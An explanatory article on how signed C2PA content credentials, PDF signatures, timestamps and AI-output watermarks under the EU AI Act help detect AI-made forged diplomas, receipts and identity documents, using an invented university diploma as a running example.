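# Signed provenance metadata and blockchain registries against forged documents in the age of AI

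## What a document check has to establish

Document verification means deciding whether a diploma, receipt, identity card or other record is what it appears to be. Employers, banks, universities and courts do this every day, and for a long time they could rely on the difficulty of forging the paper, seal and letterhead well. Generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, has removed much of that difficulty. Two technical responses are in use. One attaches a signed record of a file's history to the file, under a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The other stores fingerprints of genuine certificates on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, so that anyone can check a certificate against it.

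In an invented example, Mira Solano applies for a job and sends the employer a PDF diploma with Halvern University's name at the top. According to the text, the university awarded her a Bachelor of Science in chemistry on 12 June 2026, with a final mark of 68 out of 100. Her student number, 417, is in one corner, and the registrar's signature is at the foot of the page.

The employer checking the diploma has to establish its integrity, origin and truth. Integrity is whether the file's bytes, the raw data that make it up, are the same as when the issuer finished it. Origin is whether Halvern University, the named issuer, produced them. Truth is whether Solano earned this degree with this mark. When people ask whether a diploma "is real", they combine these three questions, which can easily have different answers. A file can arrive unaltered from somebody who has nothing to do with Halvern,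 and Halvern can issue a diploma with a typing error in the mark. A failed integrity test is also weaker evidence of fraud than it may seem, because a PDF program may rewrite some of the bytes when Solano opens her diploma and saves it again, without changing a word on the page.

### Four kinds of forgery

Forgers differ in which of these questions they need the checker to get wrong.

| What the forger does | With the Halvern diploma | Question under attack |
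|---|---|---|
| Alters a genuine document | Changes the mark from 68 to 86 | Integrity |
| Fabricates a document from nothing | Produces a Halvern diploma for someone who never enrolled | Origin |
| Impersonates the issuer | Poses as Halvern's registry and vouches for the diploma | Origin |
| Obtains a genuine document by fraud | Has a stand-in sit the exams, so that Halvern issues the diploma itself | Truth |

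A test for tampering will find nothing wrong with a fabricated file, because there was no original to alter. The checker has to ask who made it. Impersonation is even harder to catch, because the forger has counterfeited the source that a careful checker would consult. A diploma obtained by fraud passes every technical test, because the university did produce the file and nobody has altered it since. Only facts outside the file, such as who took the exam, can expose the deception.

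A single fraud can combine several of these. In October 2026 police in the Indian city of Ahmedabad accused two men of selling 686 fake passes to garba dance events for around 800,000 rupees. According to the police account in IANS's *ChatGPT-made fake passes, Instagram ads* (2026), the main suspect used ChatGPT to make the passes from information and images on the organisers' websites and social media pages, then sent them from email addresses that resembled the organisers'. The scheme thus combined fabrication with impersonation. A buyer who compared a pass with the official website would have found matching artwork, and a glance at the sender's address would have helped little. Businesses face the same combination in fake invoices. Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime*, which covers an assessment by the European police agency Europol, describes well-falsified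 invoices as a common part of schemes in which fraudsters pose as a company's managers or suppliers by email.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. A toy version is enough to show the idea. Write Solano's student number and mark in a row, 41768, then multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and add up the results:

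4 + 2 + 21 + 24 + 40 = 91

Now change the mark to 86. The row becomes 41786, and the sum is different:

4 + 2 + 21 + 32 + 30 = 89

An employer who had received the number 91 from the university would know that something had changed, though not what.

The toy hash is far too weak for real use, because a forger who also changed the student number from 417 to 427 would bring the total back to 91. Real hash functions scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one character gives a completely different result. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash usually written as 64 letters and digits. Designers of these functions aim to make it practically impossible to find a second file with the same hash.

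The employer still needs a hash that Solano could not have replaced. If she supplies both the file and the hash, she can change her mark, compute a new hash and send the matching pair. Blockchain registries address this by keeping the hash on a ledger that certificate holders cannot rewrite. A digital signature instead lets the hash travel with the file in a form that only the issuer could have made.

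To sign documents, Halvern generates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps one secret and publishes the other. When the registrar signs the diploma, the software computes the file's hash and uses the secret key to turn it into a signature value. The employer's software computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If anyone has changed the mark, it does not fit, and the same goes for a signature from somebody without the secret key. (The picture of the registrar's handwriting at the foot of the page is no protection of this sort. Anyone can copy it.)

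A successful test therefore establishes integrity and part of origin. It shows that someone with the matching secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the signer was Halvern, because anybody can generate a pair of keys and label the public one "Halvern University". A certificate authority is an organisation that addresses this problem by checking who controls a key and then signing a certificate, a small file that links the public key to a name. The employer's software has a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The employer must now trust the authority to have checked properly, which is usually easier than judging every university's key separately but allows an impersonator to target the authority.

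Certificates have an end date, but sometimes they need to become invalid sooner. If a thief copies Halvern's secret key, the thief's signatures will pass the same mathematical test as the registrar's. The authority can then revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it and publishing that fact. This protects the employer only if the employer's software checks whether the certificate has been revoked. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) treat this check as essential because without it forgers can keep using a compromised key undetected.

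Universities also need a way to revoke diplomas. Suppose Halvern discovers next year that Solano plagiarised her thesis, and revokes her degree. Her PDF is still byte-for-byte identical to the file the university signed, so the signature is still valid. An employer who checks only the file will learn what Halvern stated in June 2026, but not that it has since revoked the degree.

### Provenance, authenticity and truth

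Provenance is the record of who or what made a file, when, and how it changed afterwards. For Solano's diploma, the record might run from the registrar's software, through a conversion to PDF, to the university's signature. Golaszewski and colleagues distinguish provenance from authenticity, which for them includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. For documents, it also helps to separate authenticity from truth. A diploma is authentic if the named issuer issued it, and true if its statements are correct.

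If a Halvern clerk types 86 instead of 68, the diploma is authentic but false. A graduate who loses her diploma and fabricates a replacement with the correct mark has a document that is true but inauthentic. Accurate provenance may not settle whether a document is authentic or true. For example, a photograph of a forged diploma can have provenance that correctly records that it was taken on a phone. A record of AI use doesn't prove forgery either, since a university might use an AI tool to translate its certificates or tidy up their layout.

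Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, state in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. This works reasonably well for diplomas, because the employer mainly wants Halvern's confirmation. A valid signature is much less useful on a receipt from a café that nobody in the accounts department has heard of.

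### What is known about AI-made forgeries

It is harder to say how often forgers now use AI than the warnings suggest, because the best official figures cover AI-related fraud of all kinds. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, victims named AI as a factor in 956 fraud reports in the 2025–26 financial year, up from 193 the year before, according to the City of London Police (2026). Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Most of these cases probably have little to do with documents, since investment fraud was the largest category and its victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures endorsing a scheme. The count also depends on victims recognising AI, which they have little chance of doing with a well-forged payslip.

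Cifas, a British non-profit whose members pool their fraud cases in a national database, recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year. When it announced *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), Cifas warned that AI lets criminals create fake documents "at speed and scale", but it gave no count of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reported that identity fraud rose 9% to nearly 130,000 cases in the first half of 2026, while filings for "false identity" fell by 35%. That fall is not what the warning would suggest, though Cifas still cited intelligence of growing concern about digitally manipulated documents. Criminals may have found it easier to steal real identities than to invent new ones, or the invented ones may have improved and members missed more of them. The database can't show which, because it only includes detected cases. INTERPOL's *Global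 Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes an increase, in reports from member countries, in "synthetic" identity fraud, where criminals use AI to build a new identity out of real and fake information.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Documents Used in Fraud Scheme in Romania* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that scammers in Cugir used AI-generated identification to pose as central bank and police officials. They persuaded a woman to transfer nearly 69,000 lei, which the police recovered. The New Indian Express' *Mumbai man held over fake PMO ID card used ChatGPT* (2026) reported in September that police had alleged in court that a man arrested at a Mumbai shopping mall used ChatGPT to make an identity card of the Indian prime minister's office. Both cases involved an official's card, which a member of the public has no obvious way to check.

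For fraud rates, one has to rely on companies that sell protection against fraud. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-prevention services, reported in *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026) that just one in 100 failed identity checks involves a deepfake document, image or video, though this count excludes forgeries good enough to pass. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), executives at Sumsub, which sells identity checks, report that the volume of identity fraud is falling while attacks grow more complex. Forgers also still use physical workshops. In May 2026 police in Alicante, Spain, seized about 800 forged European identity documents and the equipment for producing them (The Brussels Times, *Europol dismantles migrant smuggling workshop forging EU IDs in Spain*, 2026).

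AI seems to have changed ordinary behaviour most with receipts. Four in ten US employees admitted to having made fake expense receipts with AI in a survey by Emburse (*Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI*, 2026). In the UK, 29% admitted to generating or manipulating receipts with AI (Emburse, *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI*, 2026). Emburse sells expense-management software, so it benefits when employers are alarmed, and the surveys don't measure how many false claims employers paid. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) describes AI as now the leading way to fake a receipt, having overtaken ready-made templates.

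Loan applications show a similar pattern, with larger sums. In a survey of 1,018 Australians, nearly one in five said they had used AI on loan documents, most often to alter bank statements, employment papers and payslips (Martin, 2026, *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents*). Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest, went to the police over about A$1 billion of possible mortgage fraud. Some of the documents were believed to be AI-made (The Nightly, *Commonwealth Bank reports itself to police over possible $1 billion mortgage fraud*), but neither the bank nor the authorities had disclosed how the suspects might have used AI (Information Age, *AI heist CBA calls police over $1b loan fraud*). Australia's securities commission, ASIC, warned in November 2026 that AI is accelerating financial fraud (Tchetchenian, 2026, *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have ‘chilling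 effect’ on consumers*). Three months earlier, the financial-crime agency AUSTRAC had referred mortgage brokers to the authorities on suspicion of involvement in a fraud scheme (Tchetchenian, 2026, *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*). Brokers pass documents on to lenders, so a lender cannot assume that everyone who handles a document wants a forgery caught.

The evidence is thinnest for diplomas. In Times Higher Education's *Global cooperation needed to tackle ‘disease’ of fake degrees* (2026), experts warned of a "dramatic increase" in fake degrees because of AI, but university data to measure the increase are hard to find. The items police seize can look old-fashioned. In Bareilly, India, officers arrested a man in October 2026 and recovered 27 allegedly fake documents and 11 stamps, after a customer complained of losing 50,000 rupees over fake marksheets for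 a bachelor's degree, according to Rediff's *Bareilly Police Bust Fake Marksheets Racket, One Arrested* (2026).

Courts have documented the problem in more detail because judges must give reasons. The law firm Ashurst notes that guidance to the judiciary in October 2025 warned of AI-made text, images and video. In September 2025, the California judge Victoria Kolakowski threw out a civil claim, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, because the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the order at length. In two videos of a supposed witness, the mouth movements did not match the words. In a doorbell-camera picture, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background. Kolakowski also found that screenshots of group chats were AI products or at least materially altered. These forgeries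 failed largely because they were clumsy. Kolakowski made no finding on several other suspect exhibits, for lack of the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them.

One of the plaintiffs tried to shift the blame for a video onto the woman it supposedly showed. Judge Kolakowski used the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the footage, to reject this. The video had apparently been recorded on an iPhone 6 Plus, which is far too old to run Apple's AI features. The judge added "assuming the veracity of the metadata", a sensible caution because ordinary metadata is unsigned and, as Young and colleagues point out, easy to edit.

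## How a content credential is built into a document and checked

A content credential, which C2PA calls a manifest, is a signed record of the kind of information that Judge Kolakowski had to take from unsigned metadata. Suppose that Halvern University makes its diplomas with a program from an invented vendor, Larkfield Software, and that the program attaches a manifest to every PDF it creates. The program follows *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification.

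### Assertions, claim and signature

A manifest starts with assertions, each a single statement about the file. For Solano's diploma, one assertion might record that Larkfield's program created the file, and another might give the title and creation date. A third contains a hash that ties the manifest to the PDF. In its implementation guidance, C2PA requires every standard manifest to include at least one assertion about actions, which records whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. Software that creates content must also specify the kind of source. For instance, if an AI model generates a video from a text prompt, the manifest labels the source as media from a trained algorithm.

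Larkfield's program computes a hash of each assertion, lists these hashes in a claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. In symbols:

s = Sign(k, C), where C contains H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the assertions, H is the hash function, C is the claim, k is the secret key and s is the signature. One signature protects all the assertions, because changing any assertion changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the claim. For H, C2PA permits SHA-256 and the longer-output SHA-384 and SHA-512.

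The claim sorts the assertions into two lists. C2PA attributes "created" assertions to the signer, while "gathered" ones come from other sources, including anything a person typed in. If a Halvern clerk enters the words "Issued by the Registry", the signature protects them from later changes, but Larkfield doesn't vouch for them. An employer could easily miss this difference, since one signature covers both lists. Even created assertions may be false. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) explains that content credentials do not establish whether provenance information is true, only whether it is well-formed and free from tampering.

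### The hard binding

The assertion that ties the manifest to the PDF is called the hard binding. It contains a hash of the file, which creates a circular problem because the manifest sits inside that same file. If the program hashed the whole PDF and then wrote the result into it, the PDF would change and the hash would be wrong. The program therefore reserves a gap for the manifest, hashes everything outside the gap, and fills the gap in afterwards. The binding is:

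d = H(all bytes of the file outside the excluded ranges)

The resulting digest, d, goes into the binding assertion. In an example from C2PA, the excluded range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. The assertion records both numbers so that the validator, the software that checks the credential, can leave out the same bytes. Nobody can enlarge the range later without detection, because that would change the assertion and therefore its hash.

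Bytes inside an excluded range can change without affecting the digest. C2PA advises using a single range where possible, to make it harder to insert material. It also requires the signing software to ensure that changes to excluded bytes cannot alter how other programs interpret the file. A validator reports any additional excluded ranges but doesn't reject the file for them.

Most PDFs also have ordinary metadata, such as an author field. C2PA recommends including it in the hash where possible, but the signer isn't responsible for its accuracy. If the author field contains "Halvern University", a matching digest shows only that nobody has changed the field since Larkfield's program signed the file.

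### One changed mark

The toy hash of Solano's student number and mark shows how these layers work together. Suppose the digits 41768 are everything in the PDF outside the excluded range. Their hash is 91, which the binding assertion records. Hashing the assertion in the same way gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 11. The claim therefore lists 11, and Larkfield's program signs the claim.

Suppose Solano changes her mark from 68 to 86, then tries to hide the change by updating the numbers in the manifest to match.

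| What she has changed | What the validator finds | C2PA's name for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The mark | The file's hash is 89, but the binding assertion records 91 | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` |
| The mark and the binding assertion | The assertion's hash is 26, but the claim lists 11 | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
| The mark, the binding assertion and the claim | The signature does not fit the claim | `claimSignature.mismatch` |

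Each correction causes a mismatch one layer up, until the mismatch reaches the signature, which she cannot correct without Larkfield's secret key. If she signed a new claim with her own key, every hash would match and the signature would be valid. The employer would then be protected only if the validator flagged the signer as untrusted.

### Timestamps

Solano will use her diploma for decades, but Larkfield's signing certificate may expire within a year or two. Under C2PA's rules, a manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or the authority revokes it.

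To avoid this, Larkfield's program can contact a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs statements about when data existed. The program sends a hash of its signature, and the authority returns a signed statement of the time, which the program stores in the manifest. In 2040, an employer's validator can confirm that the signature already existed in June 2026, when Larkfield's certificate was still in force. A program that is offline when it signs can add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. The signing program can also record its own claimed signing time, but validators don't use this to decide whether the certificate was in force, because no outside party has confirmed it.

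A timestamp shows when a signature existed, not when Solano earned her degree. A diploma dated 2016 with a timestamp from 2026 may be a backdated forgery or a replacement the university issued.

### Earlier versions

Files often change for legitimate reasons. Suppose a careers service adds a cover page to Solano's PDF. The original digest no longer matches the file, so the service's software, if it supports C2PA, creates a new manifest with its own hard binding and signature. The new manifest lists the original diploma as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for a file used to make another. The software should also copy the original manifest into the new file, and it must validate the ingredient and record the results. Ingredients can also be components, such as an image of the university's seal.

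The file now contains a chain of manifests. The validator compares the file only with the hard binding in the most recent one, called the active manifest. It can confirm that Larkfield's program signed a claim in the earlier manifest, but it cannot check the original digest because it does not have the original file. The employer therefore has to trust the careers service's software, which recorded that the only change was an extra page. Asking Solano for the original PDF would be safer.

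Later software may remove some assertions from an ingredient's manifest, for example because they reveal a location. C2PA calls this redaction. The software has to record what type of assertion it removed, and it must not remove the hard binding or the list of actions.

The chain can also have gaps, because people edit files in programs that do not update the manifest. According to C2PA, a later credential can still support trust in such a file, based on who signed it. That may be good enough for a cropped photograph. With a diploma, the unrecorded edit could be a changed grade, and the next program would then sign the altered version.

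### What the validator does

The employer's validator first looks for a manifest inside the file. If there is none, it can follow a web address in the file's metadata or in the web server's response, or look in the same folder for a file with the same name and the extension `.c2pa`. A watermark or content fingerprint, known as a soft binding, may also help find a manifest that has been separated from its file. If no manifest is found, the employer has no evidence from this check about whether the diploma is genuine.

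If the validator finds a manifest, it has to check the signature, the signer, the time, the certificate's status and the hashes. C2PA lists the main phases in no particular order, but it requires the validator to look for a valid timestamp before deciding whether to trust the certificate, because the timestamp determines which date the validator should use.

The validator checks the signature on the claim with the public key in the signer's certificate. The manifest contains this certificate and those of any intermediate authorities. If a large authority has authorised a smaller one that certified Larkfield, the validator follows the certificates from Larkfield's upwards until it reaches an authority on its trust list. If it can't reach one, it reports the signer as untrusted.

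The validator next checks whether the certificate was in force at the time of signing or, if there is no valid timestamp, whether it is in force now. To check whether the certificate has been revoked, the validator can read a signed status report that Larkfield's program obtained from the certificate authority and stored in the manifest. It can also query the authority online, but C2PA makes this optional because the query may reveal which file the employer is checking. If a thief copies Larkfield's key in 2028 and the authority revokes the certificate, a diploma with a timestamp from 2026 can remain valid because it was signed before the revocation.

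The validator also compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and the PDF with the digest in the hard binding. If the digest doesn't match, somebody may have altered the file, or the validator may have found the wrong manifest. C2PA acknowledges that the validator cannot distinguish these cases. An employer who gets this result should ask for another copy before accusing anyone of fraud.

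C2PA uses three labels for the result. A manifest is "well-formed" if its structure and contents follow the rules. It is "valid" if the signature also verifies, the certificate was in force, and the validator has not found it to be revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list. The file itself is valid if its bytes match the hard binding and its active manifest is valid or trusted. Software should not display information from an invalid manifest. If it does, it must warn the user not to attribute the information to the signer.

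These labels depend on rules about excluded ranges, timestamps and revocation, and those rules have known flaws. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes purposes such as legal evidence and financial disclosures.

### The trust list

"Trusted" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and it depends on which list of authorities a validator uses. By default, validators use C2PA's list of authorities that certify the makers of signing hardware and software. According to imgkey's *The C2PA standard*, an anonymous online overview, this list is governed separately from the specification, and an older interim list has been frozen since 1 January 2026. Validators that use different lists can reach different results for the same diploma.

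C2PA also runs a conformance programme to assess whether signing products, validators and certificate authorities follow its rules. This can give the employer some confidence that Larkfield's program builds manifests correctly and protects its keys, but it provides no evidence about Halvern's diplomas, because nobody in the programme has examined them.

C2PA recommends that validators let users add authorities to the list, including those that issue certificates for signing documents. A validator may also offer a private "address book" of individual signers whom the user trusts. An employer that hires many Halvern graduates could obtain the university's certificate directly and add it to the address book. This would work well for a few universities but would be impractical for a company that receives diplomas from hundreds. It also requires Halvern to sign the manifests with its own key,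 which is not how C2PA signing normally works.

### Whom the signature names

The signature on a content credential normally identifies the program that made the manifest, or that program's vendor. Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, C2PA has designed its default trust list for hardware and software. That version also removed the manifest fields that identified people. So when Solano's employer sees a trusted signature on the diploma, the name beside it may be Larkfield Software. This confirms that Larkfield's program produced the file, but not that the person using it worked for Halvern, because the signature would name Larkfield whoever the customer was.

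A record of which tool made a file can be quite useful for photographs, because people often want to know whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. It is less useful for a diploma, because an employer hardly cares which program laid it out.

The Creator Assertions Working Group has written a separate specification, *Identity Assertion*, to fill this gap. It defines an additional assertion that lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and bind that identity to a file and, optionally, to particular assertions in the manifest. Halvern could use a certificate in its own name for this. The manifest would then identify Larkfield as the maker of the software and Halvern as the party behind the diploma.

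This helps only if the employer's validator supports the additional specification. C2PA's own rules don't require special tests for assertion types that other bodies have defined. A validator that follows only those rules would confirm that nobody had altered the identity assertion since signing, but it wouldn't test whether the identity was genuine. Even a genuine identity doesn't show that its owner has the right to award degrees, since a diploma mill can also prove that it controls its own name.

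Attaching identities to files also raises a privacy concern. A signed name travels with every copy, including those that reach people the author never had in mind. This could endanger a whistleblower who passes on an internal memo, or a witness who films police violence. Keeping the identity assertion optional reduces the danger but may not remove it. If most honest authors attached their names, readers might come to distrust anonymous files, and people with good reasons for anonymity would feel pressure to give it up. Redaction is only a partial remedy, because it leaves a record that someone removed an assertion of that type and doesn't affect copies already in circulation.

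C2PA's design goals include giving users control over their information and preventing harm to vulnerable groups, which is a good argument for keeping personal identities out of the required part of the manifest. That argument is much weaker for diplomas. Halvern's name is already at the top of the page, and the university wants people to know that it issued the document. It could sign as an institution and leave out the name of the clerk who handled it. Solano's name is on the diploma too, but she chooses whom to send it to.

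### Manifests and signatures in a PDF

A PDF can carry the university's digital identity without a content credential. The format has long had its own digital signatures, which use hashes, keys and certificates in the way described for Halvern's registrar. PDF readers check these signatures against trust lists. Adobe's Acrobat, for example, uses Adobe's Approved Trust List and the European Union's lists of trust-service providers. These are separate from C2PA's list, so a PDF reader may accept Halvern's signature even though a C2PA validator doesn't recognise the authority that certified the university.

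An ordinary PDF signature in Halvern's name is better evidence of a document's origin than a content credential in Larkfield's name. The content credential adds a standard record of the file's history, including which software created it, whether AI generated any of the content, and which earlier files went into it. Solano's employer would probably care more about the university's signature, but might also want the history if something looked odd.

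A PDF can have both a content credential and a PDF signature. Under the May 2025 edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software reserves space for the PDF signature before it creates the manifest. The hard binding's digest then leaves out two ranges, one for the manifest and one for the PDF signature. Once the manifest is in place, Halvern signs the entire PDF, including the manifest. Adding the PDF signature doesn't break the content credential, because the digest doesn't cover that space, but changing the manifest afterwards would break the PDF signature.

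Adding a manifest to a diploma that Halvern has already signed is harder, because a PDF "certifying signature" can restrict later changes. Halvern can choose from three settings, and only the most permissive one allows a manifest, which the software must add as a file attached to an annotation.

The manifest is stored in the PDF as an embedded file, much like an attachment, and the document's internal catalogue points to it. A PDF program can save a change by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the original bytes in place, which C2PA calls an incremental update. Most file formats allow only one set of manifests per file, but C2PA allows each incremental update to a PDF to contain its own set. The validator treats all the sets as one collection, with the most recent manifest as the active one. If a single update contains more than one set, the validator ignores those sets but still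 processes the earlier ones.

Individual parts of a PDF can have manifests too. The photograph on an identity document, for example, could have a manifest from the camera that took it. C2PA recommends listing such a photograph as an ingredient in the manifest for the whole document, so the validator can follow its history.

### Office files, web pages and plain text

Universities and companies also send out Word files and spreadsheets. C2PA supports Office Open XML, the formats used by modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, as well as OpenDocument, OpenXPS and the e-book format EPUB. All of these are ZIP archives, single files that contain smaller ones. A Word document, for instance, contains separate files for the text, the styles and each picture.

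For these formats, the software hashes every file in the archive except the manifest. It also hashes the archive's directory, which lists the contents, so that nobody can add another file unnoticed. The manifest goes into a folder called `META-INF`. If Halvern also uses Office Open XML's built-in digital signatures, it has to apply them before the software adds the manifest because, according to C2PA, those signatures cannot cover the archive's directory. This is the reverse of the order for PDFs.

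Plain text is harder to handle because a text file has no separate place for metadata. In version 2.3, C2PA introduced a way to embed the manifest in the text itself as a series of invisible characters. These characters, called variation selectors, normally specify which form of the preceding character to display.

Version 2.4, from April 2026, has three methods for text, which appear in the documentation of a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The invisible characters are for unstructured text, such as the body of a reference letter, and survive copying and pasting. But the hard binding depends on the exact wording, so if Solano pasted only the flattering half of a reference into an email, the digest would not match.

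For structured text, the manifest goes between fixed opening and closing lines, in a comment or a block of information at the top of the file. *Crate c2pa_structured_text*, the documentation of another library, lists source code, configuration files and markup among the uses. In a web page, an HTML element contains the manifest or links to it. Halvern could use this method for an online transcript.

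imgkey lists version 2.4 as the current one in an undated index of image-provenance standards. A validator doesn't have to support the latest version. C2PA requires it to be compatible with at least one, and lets it skip parts of a manifest that it doesn't recognise. Halvern could therefore follow the newest rules for its transcripts and still find that an employer's software has no way to read the credential.

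## Who attaches credentials to documents, and which documents go unmarked

AI companies attach credentials to their systems' output to show that it is synthetic, while governments and universities sign their own files to show that they are official. A forger wants to avoid the AI mark and obtain the official signature. The lack of an AI mark on Solano's diploma is only weak evidence that it is genuine, because many tools don't add one. The lack of a signature from Halvern should make the employer suspicious only if Halvern signs all its diplomas.

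### The European marking rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made or AI-manipulated. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads the article, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers based outside the EU have the same duty if they offer the system there, even for free.

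The rule covers the text and images that make up a diploma or receipt, including content that mixes human and AI work. An AI edit counts as manipulation if it changes the meaning, as a new mark on Solano's diploma would. The Commission exempts spelling corrections, format conversion and translation. It also exempts very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, and technical material that stays inside a company.

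People who use AI systems professionally have separate duties, mainly to disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. Those duties don't apply to purely personal use, but the provider's duty to mark does. In one of the Commission's examples, a person who makes deepfakes for a family Christmas card doesn't have to label them, but the provider of the AI system still has to mark them. The provider's duty matters for forgery because forgers are unlikely to label their own fakes.

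However, the mark doesn't identify the forger. According to the European Commission, it concerns how content was made, and providers should not process information about the creator to produce it. They also don't have to record the file's full history. The legally required mark can therefore contain much less information than the manifest that Larkfield's program attaches to Solano's diploma. An employer who finds such a mark may learn only that AI produced or altered something in the file.

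The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes the amended Act, which gave providers until 2 December 2026 to bring systems on the market before August into compliance.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The law doesn't prescribe a particular marking technique. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the details. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that uses its own methods instead has to convince national authorities that those methods are adequate.

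*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two layers of marking for most files that people can share online. The first is metadata, such as a C2PA content credential, that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content and carries a digital signature and, where possible, a timestamp. The second is a watermark, a machine-readable pattern in the content itself that readers don't notice. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output to help recognise it later, but they cannot rely on these alone.

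The Code also requires signed metadata for "containerised text", an example of content in a format that can hold metadata. PDF and Word files seem to qualify. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark, because Bontcheva and colleagues consider that such text cannot carry metadata. (C2PA tries to attach metadata to it using invisible characters.) The Code requires this watermark only for text longer than 200 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, and many receipts would be shorter than that.

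Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge. They may restrict the detector for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, because its results can be misleading. The Code's examples of experts include police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, but not employers or banks. A university that doubts an applicant's reference letter might therefore have access to a detector that Solano's employer can't use.

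### Marks in Claude's text and files

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, signed the Code and published its marking plans in August 2026. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company as one of the first large AI developers to explain in operational terms how it would comply. Anthropic also marks output outside the EU because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the text watermark to one region.

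The text watermark relies on word choices that hardly matter to the reader. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model chooses one word at a time, and often several would do. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, it could choose "overcast" or "grey". The choice usually depends on a random number, but with the watermark it depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads the same and contains no hidden characters, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices match it. Claude's version is based on SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

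A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose that each free choice is between two equally good words, and that the key always selects one of them. Somebody who writes without the key will match its selection half the time by luck. The probability of matching all n choices is:

p = (1/2)ⁿ

For a reference letter with 20 such choices, p is about one in a million, but for a receipt with three it is one in eight, which is far too high to support an accusation. Documents like diplomas are also difficult because the model has to reproduce the name, degree, date and grade exactly, and Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark is sparser in factual passages. The watermark should therefore work better on long letters than on certificates.

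Claude attaches a C2PA content credential to files in supported formats. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives two image formats, PNG and JPEG, as examples, and *Check if a file was made with Claude*, Anthropic's tool that looks for the credential, adds a third, SVG. Claude can also create PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, according to the website Toolnavs, but Anthropic's examples leave it unclear whether these receive credentials. This matters because people commonly send diplomas, payslips and invoices as PDFs.

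In early December 2026, Anthropic listed models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as supporting both text watermarks and file credentials. The list includes models released before the law applied, although the watermark may be unreliable on some of them in certain configurations. Supported models also watermark text when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Files carry credentials only where the service offers Claude's file-generation features.

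An analysis from United Nations University argues that Anthropic's marking policy doesn't cover everything Claude makes, contrary to some press coverage. It points out that the policy doesn't cover audio or video, which Claude doesn't natively generate. More relevant to forged documents, the blog Kaamel notes that Anthropic has not fully explained whether Claude's image files carry a watermark as well as signed metadata. If they don't, Anthropic would need to show that the metadata alone works well enough.

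Anthropic says its marks indicate only that Claude may have processed the content, which a human may still have written. A missing mark doesn't rule out AI either, since the passage may be too short, the file type may be unsupported, or the mark may have been lost after creation.

### Other providers

Google watermarks text from the Gemini app and website with SynthID, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI lists both C2PA metadata and SynthID for supported images. Adobe automatically attaches content credentials to images from the website of Firefly, its AI image generator. Adobe said in 2025 that credentials were generally optional in its other programs, such as Photoshop, so a person who alters a scanned diploma by hand could leave them off.

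Three common documents show how uneven the coverage is:

| Document | Marks under the Code | Marks that providers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt as an image | Signed metadata and a watermark | Anthropic and Adobe: signed metadata. OpenAI: signed metadata and a watermark on supported images |
| Long reference letter as plain text | A watermark | Anthropic and Google: a watermark |
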